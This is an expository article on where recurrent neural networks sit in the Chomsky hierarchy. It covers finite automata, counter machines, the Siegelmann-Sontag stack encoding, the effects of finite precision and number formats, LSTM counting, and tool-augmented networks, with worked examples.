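# Recurrent neural networks in the Chomsky hierarchy, and whether favouring simpler formal languages improves generalisation

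## What does it mean to place a neural network in the Chomsky hierarchy?

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages, which are sets of strings of symbols, by the kind of machine that can recognise them. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced it in 1956 while studying the grammar of human languages. It ranges from languages that a machine with only a finite number of internal states can recognise to those that need a general-purpose computer with unlimited storage.

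A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. Because it processes strings, one can ask which level of the Chomsky hierarchy it matches. The answer bears on how well such a network will handle long inputs. It also bears on a proposal that, when many rules fit the training data, training should perhaps favour those lowest in the hierarchy, because they may generalise best to inputs unlike the training data.

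### Strings, languages and grammars

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings. A language in this sense doesn't involve meaning. For example, all strings of 0s and 1s that end in 0 form a language. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) warns that the field's use of familiar words in technical senses can cause confusion.

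Most languages of interest contain infinitely many strings, so we describe them with a finite set of rules called a grammar. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) gives a grammar for binary palindromes, strings of 0s and 1s that read the same in both directions. In this grammar, a placeholder P can become nothing, 0, 1, 0P0 or 1P1. Starting from P, these rules produce only palindromes. For example, P can become 0P0, then 01P10, then 0110.

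A recogniser reads a complete string and accepts or rejects it. It recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and no others.

### The four classes and their machines

Chomsky sorted grammars by the form of their rules, and each form corresponds to a type of machine. In the table, capital letters are placeholders, lowercase letters are final symbols, and Greek letters stand for any mixture of the two.

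| Class | Machine | Memory besides its states | Form of the rules | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | None | A → a, or A → aB | Parity |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | A stack, with only the top item in reach | A → α | aⁿbⁿ, Dyck-1, Dyck-2 |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | A tape whose length is proportional to the input | αAβ → αγβ | ww |
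| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | An unlimited tape | γ → α | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

All four machines have a finite automaton at their core. It has a fixed number of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol just read. The classes are nested, so every regular language is also context-free, and so on up the hierarchy. When people call a language context-free, they usually mean that it is context-free but not regular.

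Parity is the set of binary strings with an even number of 1s. A finite automaton can recognise it with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) instead define parity as the set of strings with an odd number of 1s, which the same automaton recognises if the other state is the accepting one.

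No finite automaton recognises the language aⁿbⁿ, which contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Suppose one with k states did. The strings of a's of lengths 1 to k + 1 outnumber the states, so two of them, of lengths i and j, leave the automaton in the same state. It then treats whatever follows in the same way, so if it accepts i a's followed by i b's, it also wrongly accepts j a's followed by i b's. An automaton with a stack can recognise the language by pushing each a, popping one for each b, and accepting if the stack is empty at the end and no a came after a b.

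Dyck-1 is the set of correctly nested strings of one kind of bracket, such as (()()). A machine can recognise it by tracking only the nesting depth, which must never drop below zero and must end at zero. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, and depth is no longer enough, since ([)] has the right number of each bracket but in the wrong order. The machine has to store the whole sequence of brackets still open, and at depth d there are 2ᵈ possible sequences. Dyck languages appear often in this literature because they represent nested structure in general. By a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger, which Merrill (2021) cites in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, every context-free language is the result of intersecting a Dyck language with a regular language and then rewriting the symbols.

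Each string in the language ww consists of some string w written twice in a row, as in 011011. A stack can't check this because it returns the most recent item first, so the first half comes out in reverse, which is the order needed to check a palindrome rather than a copy. A linear bounded automaton can instead return to the start of its tape and compare the halves symbol by symbol.

Pushdown automata with exactly one possible move at each step recognise only some of the languages in the context-free row, called the deterministic context-free languages. These include aⁿbⁿ, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, but not palindromes, because nothing marks the middle of the string and the machine has to try every position as the middle. Restricting finite automata in the same way does not change which languages they can recognise.

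### Classes that the four levels leave out

Much of the evidence about neural networks depends on differences that the four levels do not capture, including some within the regular class. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages from 16 classes, most of them subregular, meaning that they lie strictly inside the regular languages. The strictly local languages are among the simplest, and each forbids a finite list of substrings. A machine can check that a string never contains aa by looking only at each pair of adjacent symbols. Other classes forbid patterns whose symbols may lie any distance apart.

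The star-free languages are a much larger subregular class. Their name comes from regular expressions, the search patterns that many text editors accept, in which a star means "repeat any number of times". A star-free expression uses only single symbols, the empty string, the empty set, union, intersection, concatenation and complement. The language "contains aa" is star-free because it can be written as anything, then aa, then anything, where "anything" is the complement of the empty set. Parity is not star-free, because it requires counting modulo 2, which no star-free expression can do. Yet parity needs an automaton of only two states and "contains aa" needs three, so a language that ranks higher in this finer ranking can need fewer states.

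Counter languages do not correspond to any level of the hierarchy. A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more whole-number counters that it can raise, lower, reset and compare with zero. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, traces a one-counter machine for aⁿbⁿ. On aabb the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0 and the machine accepts. On aaba the final a sends it into a rejecting state with the counter still at 1. Two counters are enough for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not context-free. One goes up for each a and down for each b, and the other goes up for each b and down for each c. But counter machines cannot recognise palindromes or Dyck-2, both of which are context-free. Dyck-2 needs exponentially many configurations, while the number that the counters can reach grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

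These limits hold for machines that work in real time, with one step per symbol. With unlimited time, a machine with two counters is as powerful as a Turing machine.

### The hidden state as the state of an automaton

The link between networks and automata is older than the hierarchy. As Merrill recounts, the theory of regular languages grew out of the model of nerve cells that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943. The simplest recurrent network still in use comes from Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*. Elman added a set of "context units" to an ordinary network, which hold a copy of the hidden units' previous values and feed it back in along with the next input. In present-day notation the update is

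hₜ = σ(U hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is a vector that encodes the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the old hidden state and hₜ is the new one. The matrices U and V and the vector b are learned during training. The function σ, often the hyperbolic tangent, maps each entry into a fixed range.

One of Elman's first tests was similar to parity. He gave a network with two hidden units a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), and trained it to predict the next bit. After 600 passes, its error fell at every third position, the only positions where the bit was predictable.

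Two later designs add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step and multiplies into its memory. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) gives the equations for both. The LSTM (long short-term memory) keeps a second vector, the memory cell. A forget gate controls how much of the old cell to keep, an input gate how much new content to add, and an output gate how much of the cell to pass to the hidden state. Because keeping and adding are controlled separately, an entry of the cell can rise by one at every step and so act as a counter. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) has no separate cell. Its update gate blends the old state with a new candidate in proportions that sum to one, and its reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.

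All these networks have the same form as a finite automaton: they compute the next state from the current state and the current symbol. A network's state is its hidden vector. To turn the network into a recogniser, a classifier that reads the last hidden vector replaces the automaton's list of accepting states.

For parity the match can be exact. Take two hidden units that output only 0 or 1. At each step, subtract the old value of the second unit from that of the first, and add the incoming bit. The first unit switches on if the total is at least 1, and the second if it is 2. This is an Elman update in which both rows of U are (1, −1), both entries of V are 1, b is (−0.5, −1.5), and σ outputs 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. On the string 1011 the automaton and the network run side by side:

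| Symbol read | State of the automaton | Hidden vector |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | even | (0, 0) |
| 1 | odd | (1, 0) |
| 0 | odd | (1, 0) |
| 1 | even | (1, 1) |
| 1 | odd | (1, 0) |

The network and the automaton both end on "odd" and reject. The network uses two hidden vectors, (0, 0) and (1, 1), for the automaton's single state "even", so hidden vectors and automaton states need not correspond one to one.

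A construction that goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1954 turns any finite automaton into a recurrent network. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) describes it with one hidden unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. A unit switches on when the network reads its symbol and that symbol leads from the current state to the unit's state. For parity, this gives four units, though two are enough. Conversely, a network of D on-off units is a finite automaton, because the units have only 2ᴰ possible settings. That argument no longer applies if the units can hold real numbers with unlimited digits. Proofs about the power of recurrent networks disagree largely because they make different assumptions about numerical precision.

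### Recognising, transforming and assigning probabilities

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the machines that recognise them, but many experiments train networks as transducers or language models instead. A transducer turns one string into another. A language model assigns each string a probability, usually by predicting each symbol, including a special end-of-string symbol, from those before it.

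Delétang and colleagues chose transduction because training a recogniser takes examples of strings outside the language, and there is no general way to pick a finite set of them that is sufficient. In one of their tasks, the network must reverse a string of a's and b's. The possible inputs and the possible outputs each form a regular language, but reversing the string takes a stack, so they class the task as deterministic context-free.

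Butoi and colleagues object that transduction experiments test a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well than the hierarchy of languages. They instead train networks to accept or reject strings. To generate negative examples, they start from random strings half the time and otherwise make a few random edits to strings in the language. The edited strings matter because a random string often looks nothing like a member of the language, so a network can reject it without having learned the rule. They are right that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages rather than functions, but the transduction results are still just as informative about memory, since reversing a long string takes a stack or something like one.

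The theory changes for language models because they assign probabilities to strings. The softmax function, the usual last step that converts scores into probabilities, gives every symbol a probability above zero. The model therefore never rules out any string, and someone has to choose a threshold before it can count as a recogniser. Determinism also begins to matter for finite automata, the lowest level of the hierarchy. Every finite automaton that only accepts or rejects strings has a deterministic equivalent, but some automata with probabilities on their transitions do not. Svete and Cotterell prove that language models built on Elman networks with on-off units are equivalent to deterministic probabilistic finite automata, so they cannot represent some of the distributions that finite-state machines can define.

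### What is possible, what training finds, and what happens on new inputs

Even for recognisers, the statement "Elman networks can do parity" can mean three things. It can mean that some setting of the weights recognises parity. This is a question of expressivity, and the two-unit network above shows that such a setting exists. It can mean that gradient descent, which starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on training strings, finds such a setting. Delétang and colleagues point out that gradient descent cannot search the whole space of weights, so an architecture that is universal in theory may not be universal in practice. Or it can mean that the trained network gives correct answers on strings outside its training set.

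A network can label every training string correctly without having learned the language, even when some setting of its weights would recognise that language. Suppose a network is trained to accept strings with an even number of 1s, and no training string is longer than 40 symbols. It could label them all correctly by counting 1s with a counter that stops at 40. On a string of 51 1s, the counter would stop at 40, which is even, and the network would wrongly accept the string.

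The usual test for this kind of failure is length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on strings longer than any in training. Butoi and colleagues train on strings of up to 40 symbols and test on strings of up to 500. This test can reveal a wrong rule, but it cannot prove that a network belongs at a given level. Every finite set of strings is regular, so some finite automaton, possibly enormous, can reproduce any behaviour that an experiment records. An experimental placement therefore describes how far a network's behaviour matches that of a given machine beyond the training lengths.

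Researchers treat reliable generalisation as a safety matter because people use AI systems on inputs that no one tested, and a system that passed every test may be following a rule that fails on those inputs. Delétang and colleagues open their paper with this concern.

What a network does beyond its training data depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Every learner needs such a preference because many rules can fit the same data. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, has infinitely many continuations. A neural network's bias comes from its architecture, training procedure and initial weights. Merrill's example of a bad bias is a preference for an automaton that stores the training strings as a tree, with the right label at the end of each branch. Such an automaton can be built from any finite sample and fits it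 perfectly, but it does not generalise to new strings. A preference for regular languages would not be enough to exclude it, because it is a finite automaton, which is the type of machine at the lowest level of the hierarchy.

Butoi and colleagues separate bias from expressivity by changing the validation strings, which help decide when training stops. In one set of runs, these strings are no longer than the training strings, so the data doesn't show how to continue to greater lengths and the results reflect the network's own bias. In the other set, the validation strings are up to 80 symbols long, twice the training maximum. For these runs, the paper reports the best of 40 trained networks instead of an average, to test whether the architecture can solve the task at all.

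## Are recurrent networks Turing machines or finite automata?

Recurrent networks can be equivalent to either, depending on the assumptions made about them. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine. Other proofs, which concern different networks, show that recurrent networks recognise only regular languages, the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that this lower result holds for a network with on-off units that stores its numbers in finitely many digits and does a fixed amount of work per symbol. Without those two limits, recurrent networks reach the top level of the hierarchy, that of Turing machines.

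### Storing a stack in one number

A Turing machine needs unlimited storage, which a network with a fixed number of units can only have in the digits of its hidden values. Siegelmann and Sontag use units whose values are fractions between 0 and 1. At each step, a unit computes an affine map (a weighted sum of the other values plus a constant). It then applies a function σ to the result, which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves other numbers unchanged.

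A stack of binary symbols w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, with w₁ on top, becomes the single number

q = (2w₁ + 1)/4 + (2w₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2wₙ + 1)/4ⁿ

In base 4 this is a fraction with the digit 1 for every stored 0 and the digit 3 for every stored 1. An empty stack is 0. Each stack operation is then an affine map, with clipping where needed:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Push the symbol s | q/4 + s/2 + 1/4 |
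| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) |
| Pop the top symbol s | 4q − 2s − 1 |
| Test whether the stack holds anything | σ(4q) |

A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it has the value 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Reading the top gives σ(1.25) = 1, and popping it gives 3.25 − 2 − 1 = 0.25, the value of a stack that holds a single 0. Reading again gives σ(−1) = 0, and another pop gives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, the value of the empty stack.

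Writing the stack in base 4, with the digits 1 and 3 for the symbols 0 and 1, lets the network read the top symbol exactly, however deep the stack is. A stack with 0 on top has a value from 1/4 up to just under 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. Ordinary binary fractions leave no such gap. For example, 0.1000 and 0.0111 start with different digits but are close together, and with more digits such pairs can be arbitrarily close. A clipped affine map with fixed weights changes gradually, so it can't always tell them apart.

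### From two stacks to a Turing machine

Two stacks can serve as a Turing machine's tape. One holds the symbols to the left of the head and the other holds the rest, so moving the head means popping a symbol from one stack and pushing it onto the other. The network also needs a finite control, which on-off units can provide, and a way for that control to determine which stack operation to apply.

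Choosing seems to require multiplication, with a control signal of 0 or 1 multiplying the result of each operation. J. B. Pollack, whose earlier universal network did multiply values together, had conjectured that this was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that clipping is enough. Suppose the signal c is 1 when the network should pop the symbol s and 0 when it should leave the stack alone. The new value is

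σ( σ(4q − 2s + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) )

When c is 0, the first inner term is negative and clips to 0, which leaves q. When c is 1, the second inner term clips to 0 and the first equals the popped value.

The full network takes four steps for each step of the Turing machine, plus time proportional to the length of the input. A universal version, which can run any program, needs an estimated 1,058 units, a figure Siegelmann and Sontag call very conservative. They later refined the encoding so that one network step simulates one machine step, according to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019).

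Because these networks are Turing complete, no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether a given unit will ever take the value 0. An algorithm can do this for networks of on-off units, because they have only finitely many states to check.

The weights in this construction are rational numbers. Arbitrary real weights would give more power, since one real number has infinitely many digits and could store the answers to an infinite list of questions, including questions that no Turing machine can decide. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) reviews results showing that networks with real weights decide exactly the class P/poly in polynomial time. This class contains the languages that a polynomial-time Turing machine can decide if it also receives an advice string that depends only on the input's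 length. Noise in the hidden values, however, reduces a network's power to that of a finite automaton or less.

### Precision and time

Each stored symbol takes one base-4 digit, or two bits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has a 24-bit significand, so it can hold about twelve symbols. The exponent adds no room, because the value of a non-empty stack always lies between 1/4 and 1. When the network pushes a thirteenth symbol, rounding damages the bottom of the stack. A 64-bit number has a 53-bit significand, so the same damage begins at about the twenty-seventh symbol.

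The construction also needs unlimited time. The network first loads its whole input into a stack, then runs without further input until it has an answer. Siegelmann and Sontag call their simulation linear-time, but Merrill points out that they mean linear in the Turing machine's running time. The input's length places no limit on the number of steps, whereas recurrent networks in deep learning normally take one step per symbol.

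Precision matters more than time, because extra time doesn't help a network with finitely many hidden states. Once the input ends, such a network must eventually repeat a state and then cycle, so its answer depends only on its state after the last symbol. Extra precision helps even when the network takes only one step per symbol. If a network halves a value for every a and doubles it for every b, the value returns to its starting point after aⁿbⁿ, and with unlimited digits this works for every n. This takes the network beyond the regular languages, though it also needs unlimited time to match the power of a Turing machine.

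### Why finite precision gives a finite automaton

The argument that a network of on-off units is a finite automaton extends to any network with finite precision. A network whose hidden vector has D entries of B bits each can be in at most 2ᴮᴰ states, so the language it recognises is regular. This holds for Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs, whatever their weights. Svete and Cotterell note that every recurrent language model that runs on a computer is finite-state in this sense.

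However, the automaton can be enormous. A network with 100 hidden 32-bit numbers has up to 2³²⁰⁰ states, roughly a 1 followed by 963 zeros. We can therefore infer little about strings of ordinary length from the fact that the language must be regular.

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a more concrete limit. A network reads two n-bit strings separated by a marker, u#v, and must determine whether u and v are the same. As with aⁿbⁿ, each possible u must lead to a different state, because the network would otherwise treat whatever follows in the same way. It therefore needs at least 2ⁿ states, or n bits of memory. The network with 3,200 bits could compare strings of at most 3,200 bits.

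Programmers usefully treat a laptop as a Turing machine, even though its finite memory makes it a finite automaton by this argument. They can do so because a program that compares two strings works unchanged on a laptop with more memory. Similarly, the Siegelmann–Sontag network can handle deeper stacks with the same weights if the number format gains digits. Whether a trained network can also make use of more digits depends on the rule it has learned, and one that has memorised its training strings cannot.

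### Building a network from an automaton

Minsky's construction, with one on-off unit for each pair of a state and a symbol, gives the converse. Exactly one unit is on after each step, and it shows which state the automaton is in and which symbol brought it there. To decide whether to switch on, a unit adds three numbers:

- 1 if its symbol leads from the automaton's current state to the unit's own state, and 0 otherwise. The matrix U supplies this.
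- 1 if its symbol is the one that the network is now reading, and 0 otherwise. The matrix V supplies this.
- −1, the bias.

The unit switches on if the total is above 0, which happens only when both conditions hold. For parity, if the automaton is in "even" and the network reads a 1, the four units compute the following:

| Unit | From U | From V | Total with bias | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
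| (even, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (even, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (odd, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (odd, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only (odd, 1) switches on, so the automaton is now in the state "odd". A deterministic automaton has only one next state for each symbol, so at most one unit switches on at each step.

The result also holds for units that are not on-off. The totals are always −1, 0 or 1, so ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged, gives the same values. Siegelmann (1996) proved that the result also holds for any activation function that approaches one limit for very negative inputs and a different one for very positive inputs, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

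For an automaton with N states and an alphabet of K symbols, the construction uses NK units. D on-off units have 2ᴰ settings, so about log N units are enough to give each state its own setting, but not enough to compute the transitions of every automaton. Svete and Cotterell cite a 1995 result by Indyk that, up to a constant factor, K√N units are enough for every automaton and necessary for some. A small network can therefore represent a very large automaton only if its transitions are regular enough to follow from a few shared weights.

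### Language models as probabilistic automata

A probabilistic finite automaton assigns a probability to each transition and to stopping in each state. For each state, the probabilities of stopping and of the outgoing transitions sum to 1. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the probability of a string is the sum over all paths that produce it.

Svete and Cotterell turn the state-and-symbol network into a language model by adding an output matrix with one column per hidden unit. Only one unit is on at a time, so multiplying by the matrix selects that unit's column, which holds the logarithms of the next-symbol probabilities for the current state. The softmax function converts these back into probabilities. The resulting model reproduces any deterministic probabilistic automaton exactly, as long as the matrix may contain minus infinity for symbols with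 probability 0.

A network needs more units to reproduce a probabilistic automaton, because each state can have its own, unrelated next-symbol probabilities, while the network computes them all from one shared matrix. Svete and Cotterell prove that some automata then need a number of units proportional to NK, so the reduction to √N is no longer possible in general.

Automata with more than one possible path are harder, as this example shows. After emitting a, an automaton moves to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, it emits b and stays there with probability 0.9, or emits c and stops with probability 0.1. In the other state, the probabilities are swapped. Each further b makes it more likely that the automaton is in the state that favours b, so the probability that c comes next falls from 0.5 after a to 0.18 after ab, 0.110 after abb and 0.101 after abbb. It keeps falling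 towards 0.1 without reaching it, so it takes infinitely many values. A deterministic automaton would need a separate state for each value, and so would a finite-precision network.

*Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Svete, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) shows that a recurrent language model can represent every probabilistic automaton if its precision can grow in proportion to the string's length. For each state of the automaton, the network stores the joint probability of having produced the string so far and being in that state. In the example, these probabilities are 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ and 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ after n b's. The network updates them in one step per symbol, but they need more digits each time.

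In this example the difference hardly matters in practice. A deterministic automaton that has separate states for the first four values and gives 0.1 after that would never be wrong by more than about 0.0001.

### The number format as part of the machine

Finite precision still doesn't fully describe a network, because numeric formats with the same number of bits can follow different rules. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) argue that the available numbers, the operations and the rounding rule are part of the machine. On this view, a theorem about exact numbers needs a new proof for each format.

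Their simplest example is a sum in 32-bit floating point. Take 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. Adding the first two gives 2²⁴ + 1, which needs 25 bits and rounds to 2²⁴, so adding −2²⁴ gives 0. Adding the last two numbers first gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Addition is no longer associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result. The formats they compare differ in this respect:

| Number system | If a result is too large | Storage per number | Can grouping change a sum? |
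|---|---|---|---|
| Rational numbers | Cannot happen | Grows with the string | No |
| Floating point | Becomes infinity | Fixed | Yes |
| Signed integers that clamp | Stops at the limit | Fixed | Yes |
| Unsigned integers that wrap | Starts again from 0 | Fixed | No |

A network is a well-defined automaton only if the order of operations within each update is fixed and each update finishes before the next begins. Many proofs regroup long calculations, and so does fast hardware, which may use a different order on different runs.

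The rounding rule can also add power that the formula seems to lack. Suppose a chip keeps integers between −7 and 7 and clamps anything outside that range. On this chip, subtracting 7 and then adding 7 computes ReLU. For example, −3 becomes −10, which is clamped to −7, and adding 7 gives 0, while 3 becomes −4 and then returns to 3. Nowak and colleagues use this trick to show that a recurrence whose formula is linear can simulate any finite automaton.

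They use algebra to find out which languages a given format allows. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an element that changes nothing when combined with another, such as the whole numbers with addition and 0. Every language has a syntactic monoid, in which two strings count as the same element if swapping one for the other inside any string never affects whether that string belongs to the language.

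For parity, strings with an even number of 1s form one element, and strings with an odd number form the other. Joining two odd strings gives an even one, and joining an odd and an even string gives an odd one. This is addition modulo 2, written ℤ/2ℤ. A language is regular exactly when its syntactic monoid is finite. The syntactic monoid of aⁿbⁿ is infinite, because a, aa, aaa and so on each need a different number of b's to complete them and are therefore different elements.

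A network also has a transition monoid, made up of the functions by which input strings map hidden vectors to hidden vectors. The two-unit parity network described earlier can reach three hidden vectors, and its input strings act on them as only five different functions, those of the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. Merging the three functions that come from strings with an even number of 1s into one element, and the two that come from strings with an odd number into another, gives ℤ/2ℤ. One monoid divides another, as ℤ/2ℤ divides this one, if it can be obtained by taking a part of the other that is closed under the operation and consistently merging elements.

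In a multi-layer network, the state of a lower layer influences what the layer above does. The wreath product is the monoid that describes this arrangement. Each of its elements consists of one function for the lower layer and, for each state of the lower layer, a function for the upper one. For example, suppose the lower layer tracks the parity of the 1s read so far, and the upper layer also has two states but switches only when the network reads a 1 while the lower layer is in "odd". Together they count 1s modulo 4, with the lower layer as the last binary digit and the upper layer as the digit it carries to.

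Nowak and colleagues prove that a network can recognise a language only if the language's syntactic monoid divides the wreath product of the network's layers. A 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes makes this condition usable by breaking every finite monoid down into one-bit memories and simple groups, the indivisible building blocks of finite groups. If the number format keeps a group that the language requires out of every layer, adding more layers does not help. Parity, for instance, requires the smallest simple group, ℤ/2ℤ. One linear update can track parity in integers that wrap, but not in floating point with non-negative coefficients.

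This account resolves the apparent contradiction and shows that a proof of Turing completeness does not guarantee even modest abilities on real hardware. Nowak and colleagues state that the Siegelmann–Sontag construction, run in floating point, recognises only languages from a strict subclass of the regular languages. The network loads its whole input into a stack before it computes anything, so rounding has erased most of a long input by the time the control units start to work. As a result, it fails on parity, which two on-off units can recognise. Nowak and colleagues do not ask whether gradient descent would find suitable weights, and they leave open which assumptions best describe the language models people use.

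### When external tools add power

A Turing machine's control is a finite automaton, and the machine's extra power comes from its tape. Siegelmann and Sontag encode the tape in the network's numbers. Zubić and colleagues study a finite-precision network that instead reaches its storage through an external tool. In their model, the network reads its input, then produces output symbols or sends commands to the tool, which returns replies. There are finitely many possible commands and replies.

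A tool with finite memory, such as a calculator restricted to eight digits, does not take the network beyond the regular languages. If the tool has M possible states, a larger network can track the tool's state with about log₂ M extra bits and work out every reply itself, so the whole system is still a finite automaton.

The proof also requires that the tool process the input as a finite automaton would. Without this condition, a tool with a single bit of memory could start with the right answer to any question, even an undecidable one.

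An unlimited tape is enough to make a recurrent network Turing complete, even if the tape tool can only read a cell, write a cell or move one cell left or right. For each step of the Turing machine it simulates, the network sends a read command, looks up the machine's next action, then sends a write command and a move command. It needs to store only the machine's state, the last symbol read and its place in this loop. With the tape, one fixed network can compare u and v in u#v at every length. The network can even be a single linear layer if the tool's latest reply selects the matrix that the layer applies.

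The system still has unbounded memory, but outside the network, since the number of tape cells and tool calls can grow without limit. Zubić and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also leave open how much a network gains from unbounded tools that are more restricted than a tape, such as counters and stacks.

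## What do gates, counters and stacks add?

Gates can let a recurrent network count, and an attached stack can let it track nested brackets at any depth. Neither gain appears at fixed precision, where Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs are all finite automata. The architectures differ in power when the number of bits per value can grow slowly with the string length n, usually in proportion to log n. About log₂ n bits are enough to count to n but far too few to store the string itself, so this assumption rules out packing a whole stack into the digits of one number.

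In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) combines this limit with one step per symbol. To find out what a network can do reliably under both constraints, Merrill multiplies all its weights by a factor that grows to infinity. Each gate then outputs exactly 0 or 1, and each tanh unit outputs −1 or 1. Later work calls the result a saturated network. If a saturated network recognises a language, then for any chosen length, some finite weights make the original network correct on all shorter strings.

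### How an LSTM counts

Each entry of an LSTM's memory cell follows the update

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ

Here fₜ is the forget gate, iₜ the input gate, and c̃ₜ the new content, which comes from a tanh unit. In a saturated network this leaves four possibilities:

| Forget gate | Input gate | New value of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Old value plus or minus 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Old value |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
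| 0 | 1 | 1 or −1 |

These include everything a counter needs. For aⁿbⁿ, the network holds both gates at 1 and makes the new content +1 for a and −1 for b. The table below runs this cell on aaabbb, next to a squashed unit of the Elman type that computes tanh(h + 1) for each a and tanh(h − 1) for each b:

| Symbol read | LSTM cell | Squashed unit |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0.76 |
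| a | 2 | 0.94 |
| a | 3 | 0.96 |
| b | 2 | −0.04 |
| b | 1 | −0.78 |
| b | 0 | −0.94 |

The cell returns to 0, and the network accepts if no a has followed a b. Its other units can check this order as a finite automaton would. The squashed unit has lost the count, because the third a moved it by only 0.02 and the first b cancelled the effect of all three a's. Weiss and colleagues point out that a network can postpone this problem by learning steps small enough for the lengths in its training data, but longer strings then take it out of the range where counting works.

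A GRU has gates but fails for a similar reason. It blends its old state with a candidate that lies between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves that range. If its update gate is 0 or 1, it can only overwrite a value or keep it. An LSTM whose input gate must equal 1 − fₜ fails in the same way. An Elman network can count without gates if it uses ReLU in place of tanh. It can count a's in one unit and b's in another and then compare them, but such networks are hard to train because their gradients can explode.

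Weiss and colleagues prove that an Elman network with tanh cannot keep a binary counter of three or more digits, with one unit per digit, if one symbol must raise the counter and another must lower it. In an Elman update, the current symbol only adds a constant to each unit before tanh is applied, so the effects of the two symbols on the middle digit always differ by the same amount. From 001, raising gives 010 and lowering gives 000, so the raising symbol must push the middle digit higher than the lowering symbol does. But from 011, raising gives 100 and lowering gives 010, so the raising symbol must push that digit lower than the lowering symbol does. An Elman network can still count up to a fixed limit by simulating a finite automaton, with separate units for each value.

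Weiss and colleagues also trained ten-unit networks on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256, and plots of its cell showed entries that rose and fell with the count. The GRU wrongly accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ for n above 38, well within its training range. The LSTM eventually failed because its gates were not fully saturated. For example, if each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, the counter still holds 0.98 after 98 of each, so it reaches 0 one b too late.

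Even with perfect gates, a network would not be able to count indefinitely in a fixed number format, although Weiss and colleagues describe their networks as having finite precision. A 32-bit floating-point counter stops at 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, because adding 1 then rounds back to the same number. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, the counter stops at 256.

### A hierarchy with two measures

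Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, rank saturated networks by two properties. One is memory (also called state complexity or space complexity), which is the number of bits needed to distinguish all the configurations a network can reach on strings of length up to n. Each unit in a saturated Elman network has only two possible values, so the network's memory is constant. An LSTM cell entry can take any whole value from −n to n, so k entries have up to (2n + 1)ᵏ settings, which take on the order of log n bits to distinguish.

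Like a counter machine, a saturated LSTM therefore can't recognise Dyck-2, or even palindromes with a marked middle. Ten counters, for example, have too few joint settings to distinguish all binary strings of length n once n reaches 72.

*Rational Recurrences* (2018) defines the other property, rational recurrence, which concerns how a network computes its state. An architecture is rationally recurrent if weighted automata can compute every entry of its hidden state. A weighted automaton works like a probabilistic automaton, except that its transitions can have any numbers as weights. Equivalently, it multiplies together one matrix per input symbol.

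A weighted automaton can compute a function on strings if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank. This matrix is an infinite table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry is the function's value on the prefix followed by the suffix. Finite rank means that a finite set of rows yields all the others as weighted sums.

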